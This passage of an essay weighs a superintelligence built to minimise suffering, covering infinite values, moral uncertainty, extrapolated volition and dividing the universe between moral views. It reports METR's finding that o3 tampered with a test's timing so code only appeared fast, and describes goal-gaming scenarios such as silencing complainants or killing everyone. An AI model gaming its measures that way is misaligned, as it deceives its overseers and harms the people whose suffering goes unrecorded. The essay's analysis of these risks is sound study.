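But this fails if the machine's choices have infinitely many effects. Suppose one plan spares one person in every galaxy of an infinite universe, and another spares two. Counting galaxy by galaxy, the second plan does twice as much good. Yet both spare infinitely many people, and we could match the two groups one to one with nobody left over. To prefer the second plan, the machine has to take into account how people are arranged in space, which seems to have nothing to do with how much they suffer. Turchin's machines might face such choices, because each relies on counterparts in other universes to act as it does.

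Tiny probabilities also carry even more weight when the suffering at stake is infinite. A one in a trillion chance of preventing infinite suffering has infinite expected value, so it outranks the certainty of ending all pain on Earth.

Other aims, such as maximizing total happiness, have the same problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory. Weighing suffering more heavily doesn't help, since 100 times infinity is still infinity. But a machine that also had to keep its promises, or respect a right not to be killed, would still have some guidance when the totals were useless.

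### Fewer complaints and the same pain

In the formulas, *S* is a number the machine already knows. In practice, the machine would have to estimate suffering from outward signs, which can disappear while the suffering continues. Some patients wake during surgery while a muscle relaxant keeps them from moving or speaking. They may be in agony, but anyone who measured pain by movement and speech would record none.

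| What the machine measures | How it could lower the number without relieving anyone |
|---|---|
| Complaints | Make people unable or afraid to complain |
| Facial expressions | Paralyse the face |
| Stress hormones | Block the hormones |
| Activity in brain areas linked to pain | Damage those areas, even if the pain also depends on others |
| Suffering in all minds it counts as sentient | Count fewer minds as sentient |

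Researchers call it a perverse instantiation when a machine satisfies the wording of a goal in a way its designers never wanted. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) collects several examples, all about happiness. A machine told to make us smile might paralyse our faces into permanent smiles. A machine told to make everyone happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains, or kill everyone so that nobody is unhappy. Turchin similarly worries that, in his rescue, a supposedly benevolent machine might fill the universe with photographs of smiling faces instead of happy people.

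Aliman and Kester think a better measure would rule out some of these outcomes. If wellbeing included relationships, meaning and achievement as well as pleasant feelings, permanent smiles and electrodes would score badly. But a machine could still score well by secretly killing all but a few people, who would be flourishing and unaware of what had happened. Aliman and Kester suggest scoring the whole change, including how people now feel about it, and not just the final state. A machine whose only goal was to relieve suffering could follow this advice only in part. It would count people's horror at the plan as distress, but a few days of distress would matter little compared with all the suffering the plan prevented, so killing everyone might be a correct reading of its goal.

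AI systems already exploit differences between what a score measures and what it is meant to measure. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3, when asked to make a program run faster, sometimes tampered with how the test measured time so that the program only appeared fast. When the researchers asked o3 whether users would want this, it answered no. A superintelligence might understand what its designers meant by "relieve suffering" and still pursue whatever score they had used to train it.

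Giving a superintelligence other aims besides relieving suffering can limit the damage if its measure of suffering is bad. For example, a machine that measured suffering by counting complaints could lower the count by silencing people. It would have a reason not to if it also valued their freedom to speak, but none if it cared only about the count. Every goal needs a measure, so the risk of a bad one is no reason to care less about suffering.

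A machine that maximized happiness would have the same difficulty, but its mistakes might be less terrible. A universe full of false smiles might contain no feeling at all, which would be an enormous waste. If a machine meant to minimize suffering silenced people who were suffering, their agony would continue. The machine would have no reason to look for them, because its records would show no suffering.

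### One error away from torture

To recognize and relieve every kind of suffering, a machine would need a detailed model of which minds can suffer and what makes their suffering worse. A torturer could use the same model. If a programming error reversed the machine's goal from minimizing suffering to maximizing it, the machine could use the model to create as much suffering as possible.

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that AI designs should stay far away from any design that could lead to an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Even an early AI that contained an exact description of everything we truly value would break this rule, unless its designers were absolutely sure they could make it pursue those values correctly. Such a description also contains the information needed to work out what we would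 most hate, and an error that reversed the sign of the AI's goal could make it pursue that instead. How bad such an error would be depends on the goal.

| Intended goal | Result of reversing the sign |
|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | As few paperclips as possible |
| As little suffering as possible | As much suffering as possible |
| As much happiness minus suffering as possible | As much suffering and as little happiness as possible |
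| As much happiness as possible, ignoring suffering | No happiness, perhaps because nobody is left |

A classical utilitarian machine is therefore as dangerous in this respect as one designed only to relieve suffering. Adding other values wouldn't help if the error reversed all its values at once, but it might if the error affected only one.

Smaller errors can be just as bad. The website Reducing Suffering warns of "near misses", in which designers get an AI's values almost right. Some of these could lead to astronomical suffering, and people who promote their values more successfully sometimes make the future worse by those same values.

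Turchin's revised rescue could go wrong if the machine started one moment too early, because it would then copy the agony instead of the relief, as in the 2018 version. Turchin cites Yudkowsky's warning and concludes that nobody should make an AI carry out the rescue until it is a superintelligence of proven benevolence that can judge whether the plan is good.

Designers could instead build machines that have no general model of suffering and do narrower tasks, such as developing better painkillers or growing meat from cells. Mistakes could still hurt people, though they would be much less likely to fill galaxies with torture. But a great deal of suffering would continue.

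People who care only about suffering may have the strongest reason to accept that trade-off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the narrower machines would leave 10¹² units of future suffering. A superintelligence built to minimize suffering has a 99.9% chance of preventing all of it and a 0.1% chance of an error that creates 10¹⁹ units. Its expected suffering is 10¹⁶ units, ten thousand times as much as with the narrower machines. The superintelligence would be the better choice only if the chance of such an error were below one in ten million. Unless its designers could be that confident, someone whose only priority was relieving suffering should oppose building it.

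## What should a superintelligence aim at when people disagree about suffering?

The designers of a superintelligence are unlikely to agree on how much suffering matters, and philosophers may not settle the question before it is built. The designers could give the machine a goal that takes several moral views into account, or tell it to work out what people would want if they understood more. They could also divide the universe among the people who disagree.

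### A 20 percent chance that only suffering counts

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral view is correct, and it can remain after every factual question is settled. Suppose the designers think there is a 20% chance that the suffering-only view is correct and an 80% chance that classical utilitarianism is. The superintelligence controls some lifeless galaxies and has three plans for them, one of which spends a tenth of the resources on protecting people from suffering.

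| Plan | Happiness | Suffering | Classical value | Suffering-only value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the galaxies empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fill them with happy people | 1,000 | 10 | 990 | −10 |
| Fill them, with guards | 900 | 1 | 899 | −1 |

The machine could rank moral theories by how probable they are and always give priority to the higher-ranked one. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planning method that can do this. If classical utilitarianism ranked first, the machine would fill the galaxies without safeguards. The suffering-only view would only break ties, so it would have no more influence at 49% probability than at 1%. If two theories have the same rank, the method needs another rule to choose between them.

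Maximising expected moral value takes the 20% into account. The machine multiplies a plan's value on each view by the probability of that view, then adds the results. To do this, it needs a way to compare units of value across the two views. Let *k* be the number of classical units that match one suffering-only unit. A plan's expected value is then 0.8(*H* − *S*) − 0.2*kS*. Dividing by 0.8, which doesn't change the ranking of plans, gives *H* − (1 + *k*/4)*S*. This is the weighted view with *w* = 1 + *k*/4, so a machine that is unsure between these two theories acts like one that is sure of that weighted view.

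The choice of *k* decides everything:

| How the designers match the scales | *k* | Weight on suffering | Empty | Filled | Filled, with guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unit of suffering is equally bad on both views | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | **987.5** | 898.75 |
| The gap between the best and worst plans is equally large on both views | 99 | 25.75 | 0 | 742.5 | **874.25** |
| A unit of suffering is 4,000 times as bad on the suffering-only view | 4,000 | 1,001 | **0** | −9,010 | −101 |

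The designers are 20% confident in the suffering-only view in every row, but each row has a different winner. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains the same difficulty in comparing two people's preferences. Multiplying all the numbers that represent one person's preferences by a positive constant changes none of that person's choices, so a common scale has to come from something other than choices.

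A good argument supports the first row. A classical utilitarian and someone who holds the suffering-only view can agree completely about how bad a burn is and disagree only about whether joy is worth anything. In that case, a 20% chance that joy is worthless reduces the value of all happiness by a fifth. This reasoning fits a tranquilist well, but is a worse fit for someone who accepts the suffering-only view because they think agony is far worse than classical utilitarians realise.

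The second row avoids this question, but its result depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose we add a plan to create a million units of suffering, which nobody would choose. The gap between the best and worst plans is now about a million on both views, so *k* falls to about 1 and the machine stops paying for guards.

### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom suggested a different method in 2009, an imaginary parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability. Here that means 80 classical utilitarians and 20 delegates who care only about suffering. The 80 would win every majority vote, so the delegates instead negotiate as if a lottery would decide, with each plan's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

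Without a deal, there is an 80% chance of filling the galaxies without guards and a 20% chance of leaving them empty. The classical delegates can then expect 0.8 × 990 = 792 units of value, and the others can expect −8. Both groups prefer the guarded plan, which gives them 899 and −1. The guards reduce suffering by nine-tenths and happiness by a tenth. The delegates don't need to know *k*, because each compares the plans only by his or her own theory.

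The parliament also limits the influence of any single view. If the designers gave the threshold view infinite weight to represent its lexical priority, it would determine the result of every expected-value calculation even at a probability of 1%, whereas in the parliament that probability would give it one seat in a hundred.

But the bargain depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the fallback were a majority vote, the 20 delegates would have nothing to offer on this question, although they could still trade their votes on others. The designers therefore have to choose a fallback, and none is neutral. They also need a basis for the 20% figure. The surveys suggest that few people think happiness counts for nothing, but an unpopular view can still be right.

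### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which a superintelligence would do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The designers wouldn't have to supply any probabilities. The superintelligence would build a detailed model of each person's mind and work out how that person's wishes would change with better information and more time to think. It would change only the models, not the people themselves. Then it would act on the wishes that people turned out to share.

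Relieving suffering gets whatever share people would give it after this reflection, which could be nearly everything or not much more than today. Gloor's objection to Metzinger applies here too, since the designers must still decide how the machine should settle conflicts within a single mind.

The philosopher Adrià Moret also objects that the machine consults only living humans. He compares this with consulting only the head of the company that builds it, or only men. Everyone else would be safe only as far as the people consulted happened to care about them. Nobody would risk consulting only men when it was possible to consult everybody, even if men might turn out to care about women as much as about themselves.

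Moret thinks the risk is greater for animals and digital minds than for humans. People already inflict enormous suffering on farm animals for the pleasure of eating them, which is some evidence about what they might tolerate later. If people wanted to spread wildlife to other planets or run detailed simulations of nature, a machine that followed their wishes could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. It is hard to keep a large human population suffering because people resist and escape, but wild animals suffer without anyone having to make them, and programs are easy to copy.

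His alternative consults every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, from squirrels to digital minds. At each moment, the machine acts on the extrapolated wishes of everyone who exists then, adding new beings as they come into existence. It doesn't consult the beings who would exist after its action. Otherwise, it could create trillions of programs that wanted only something trivial, and their wishes would outweigh everyone else's.

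Moret argues that this would make s-risks from the machine's own actions almost impossible. If people started a simulation full of suffering animals, those animals would immediately have a say, and they would want the suffering to stop more than anything else. This approach gives suffering great weight without making it the only concern. A contented hen's wish to go on living would also count, as a reason against an empty planet.

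The protection starts only after the victims exist, though. A fast computer could put a digital mind through a year of agony before anyone stopped it, unless the superintelligence foresaw the harm. A being that the superintelligence mistakenly classed as incapable of feeling would still have no say.

Yudkowsky also worries that animals' extrapolated wishes might be so unlike ours that we would hate the result of including them. Predators, for example, want to kill. Moret replies that their prey would have a say too, and that the wish not to suffer is about the strongest there is. Yudkowsky also thinks that designers should be fair to people who don't want animals included, and that if humans would care about animals after reflection, the original proposal already covers them. Moret answers that animals will have to live with the result too, and that it is hardly fair to leave their protection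 to other beings' goodwill.

Nobody knows what a squirrel would want if it knew more and thought faster, or whether it would still be a squirrel in any useful sense. Animals' numbers are also a problem, because if ten quintillion insects each had the same say as a person, humans would have almost none. To give insects less say, the designers would have to decide how much less, which depends on the disputed question of whose suffering matters and by how much.

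Moret doubts that anyone should try this in practice. If an error reversed the machine's goal, its knowledge of what every sentient being wants could let it do terrible damage. Trying to include animals might also provoke a backlash that left them worse off. He concludes only that his version would be better than Yudkowsky's if designers could get either one exactly right.

### Reserving a galaxy

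Another option is to give each side of the disagreement part of the universe. In *Science AMA series*, Bostrom calls matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible "hedonium". If classical utilitarianism were correct, a superintelligence that did whatever was morally right might turn the whole accessible universe into hedonium and kill us all, as in Knutsson's replacement cases. Like Shulman, Bostrom would rather leave one galaxy alone. He would keep the Milky Way for humans and animals and let the superintelligence convert the other hundred billion or so galaxies. He thinks someone can prefer this and still place great weight on morality.

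Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, doubts it. The other galaxies become hedonium either way, so the decision affects only the Milky Way. Keeping it for us might mean that 10²⁴ beings live good lives there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Pointing out how small a fraction of the universe this is seems to him like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. (He shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the galaxy, but doesn't think morality is on their side.)

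His objection is sound if classical utilitarianism is true and everyone knows it. It is weaker when nobody is sure, or when people with different views have to agree. Shulman and Bostrom consider three ways to divide resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more wellbeing than we do from the same resources. Humans could get everything, the digital minds could get everything, or humans could get 0.01% and the digital minds the rest. By a total utilitarian's standards, the last policy is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. By ordinary human standards, it may be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because 0.01% of a hundred billion galaxies is ten million galaxies.

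Baum and Owe (2022) defend a similar division in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*. Existing life would keep Earth and some region around it, perhaps the solar system or the whole galaxy, and a powerful technology would make everything else as valuable as possible. They leave open what "valuable" means, which is part of the plan's appeal because utilitarians and people who value ecosystems could both support it. Some would object that Earth should be improved like everywhere else, even if something better has to replace us. Baum and Owe have some sympathy with this argument and can't rule it out. Others would leave the whole cosmos in its natural state, but Baum and Owe doubt that a dead planet is worth preserving when it could become another Earth.

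Extreme wealth lets a society make such compromises at little cost. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a planner who cares mostly about people's wish to eat meat and only slightly about animals. This planner allows factory farming in a poor society but ends it in a rich enough one, where even slight concern for animals justifies the tiny expense. They suggest "epsilon-magnanimity", a guarantee that every value that can be satisfied with few resources gets at least a small share of them, provided that people have little objection to it apart from the expense.

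### What someone focused on suffering would ask for

Territory is worth little to someone who cares only about suffering. In the earlier example, if the 20 delegates had asked for a fifth of the galaxies and kept them empty, suffering would have fallen only from 10 units to 8. With guards in every galaxy, it falls to 1. The delegates should give up any claim to territory in exchange for rules about how everyone else treats the minds in their own galaxies.

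The guarantee that Bostrom and colleagues offer would give people who want to end all suffering only part of what they want. People who hope to live would object directly to an empty universe, however few resources it took to bring about. Few would object to a ban on torturing digital minds, and Bostrom and colleagues include preventing their mistreatment among their own policy goals. Shulman and Bostrom think any consensus should include limits on the efficient production of extreme misery, even if humans have to give something up, because humanity can thrive without producing such misery.

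Gloor argues that people with unusual values shouldn't try to build an AI that follows only their own idea of ethics. Competition would make it even harder to build a safe one. He would rather have an AI that helps everyone understand their own goals and then carries out a compromise that gives each side close to what it wants. From the point of view of someone who thinks reducing suffering extremely important, he gives three criteria for a good future:

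1. It is cooperative, with support as broad as possible.
2. It contains comparatively little suffering.
3. The plans for reaching it have safeguards against catastrophic failure.

The first criterion probably rules out ending all births, but it allows Metzinger's second scenario, in which technology abolishes suffering and people live on, if most people would find the details attractive. The word "comparatively" in the second criterion leaves room for some suffering. Gloor thinks it would be very uncooperative to object if people's idea of utopia includes rock climbing, with some fear of falling and sore muscles afterwards. He compares objecting to the complaint of a child who survived a car crash yesterday and today dislikes the colour of the new car. Even a utopia with serious suffering for some beings would be far better than a future with astronomical amounts of it.

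Gloor thinks the third criterion may offer most of the possible reduction in suffering, because near-perfect futures may be very unlikely anyway. In the invented example of a superintelligence with a 0.1% chance of a disastrous error, almost all the expected suffering came from the error, so halving the chance of that error would prevent far more suffering than removing every sore muscle from utopia.

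Someone who holds the weighted view is a more reliable partner because they could accept a future with rock climbers as good in itself, while someone who holds the suffering-only view can accept it only as part of a bargain.

### Aiming higher than the absence of harm

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, worries about the opposite mistake, where humanity avoids disaster but settles for much less than it could have had. He thinks our chance of surviving this century is probably above 80%, but that a surviving civilization will probably achieve less than 10% of the value of the best futures within reach. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, an expected gain of 2% of the best possible value. Ensuring that a surviving civilization does as well as possible would add the missing 90% in the 80%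 of cases where we survive, an expected gain of 72%, or 36 times as much.

The calculation assumes that the best futures are worth a great deal, which the suffering-only view denies. MacAskill takes s-risks seriously and says they could be the top priority on some values. In draft work, he estimates that moral uncertainty should lead us to give bad things such as suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things. He is far from certain, but he still suspects that effort is usually better spent trying to capture more of the good.

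At those weights, the machine with the lifeless galaxies would just about agree. With a weight of 10, filling the galaxies scores 900 without guards and 890 with them. Using guards scores higher once the weight is above about 11. So people who disagree only slightly about the right weight could want different things from a superintelligence.

MacAskill would aim first for what he calls "viatopia", a state of society from which people can find their way to something near the best future, whatever that turns out to be. He doesn't want anyone to commit to a particular utopia now, because we know so little about what the best futures would be like. In a viatopia, the risk of extinction would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions only after careful thought. A superintelligence built to help with this would protect the process and leave the final goal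 open. Someone worried about suffering might reply that some of the futures left open would be horrifying.

In joint work, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss agents who threaten to create something that others think terrible, and who sometimes carry out the threat. If bad things weigh heavily, a few such cases could cancel much of the value of an otherwise excellent future, so they think it is worth trying hard to prevent them, even if that requires large sacrifices. Preventing them seems necessary both for relieving suffering and for pursuing flourishing.

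They also think the timing of a deal matters. People today don't know what they would want after long reflection, so they might accept a fair procedure that they would reject once they knew. And people who are not yet rich care most about getting enough for a good life, which takes few resources. Once they have it, they may want as many galaxies as they can get, which would make agreement harder.

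*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) makes a related argument about the AI systems people already use. It compares the alignment field's focus on preventing harm to negative utilitarianism, and notes that harm is easier to measure and agree on than a good life. A system trained this way can be safe and still flatter its users or fail to help them live better. The paper says psychology once had the same gap, because its tools for diagnosing illness couldn't be used to work out what a good life was.

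The comparison with negative utilitarianism is loose. A system that refuses to help with a weapon is obeying a limit on its own conduct, much like Ohlsson's prohibition, rather than trying to minimise all suffering. It would never empty World A, but it wouldn't relieve anyone's pain there either.

Laukkonen and colleagues also want AI to support human and ecological flourishing, but not as a new single aim. They warn against systems that treat wellbeing as one quantity to maximise, because people should direct their own lives. Users and communities should choose what a system helps them pursue, with many centres of oversight and no single authority over its values. They say current training methods already use more than one standard. Developers have models criticise their own answers against written principles, set guidelines for behaviour, and train in traits such as curiosity and honesty.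 These methods can encode virtues as well as prohibitions, though Laukkonen and colleagues think developers use them mainly for prohibitions.
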